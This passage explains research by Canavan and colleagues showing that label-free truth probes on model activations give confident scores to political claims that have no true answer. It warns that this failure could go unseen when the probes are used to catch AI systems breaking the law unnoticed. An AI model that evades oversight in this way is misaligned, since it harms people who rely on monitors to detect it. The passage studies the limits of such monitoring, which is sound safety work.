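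Canavan and colleagues also ran a test that mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed true answer. An axis for truth should give the solutions extreme scores and the political claims scores near the middle. They measured what share of the total variation in scores came from the maths solutions, where 50% would mean equal confidence on both kinds. No label-free method reached 60%, although some separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. A check on the maths solutions would have confirmed the sign, but the probe would still have labelled many of the political claims true or false with similar confidence.

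A researcher with labels can discover such failures. Canavan and colleagues warn that they could be missed in the applications that most need label-free methods, such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Checks on easy questions would still confirm the sign, but no one could check the answers that matter.
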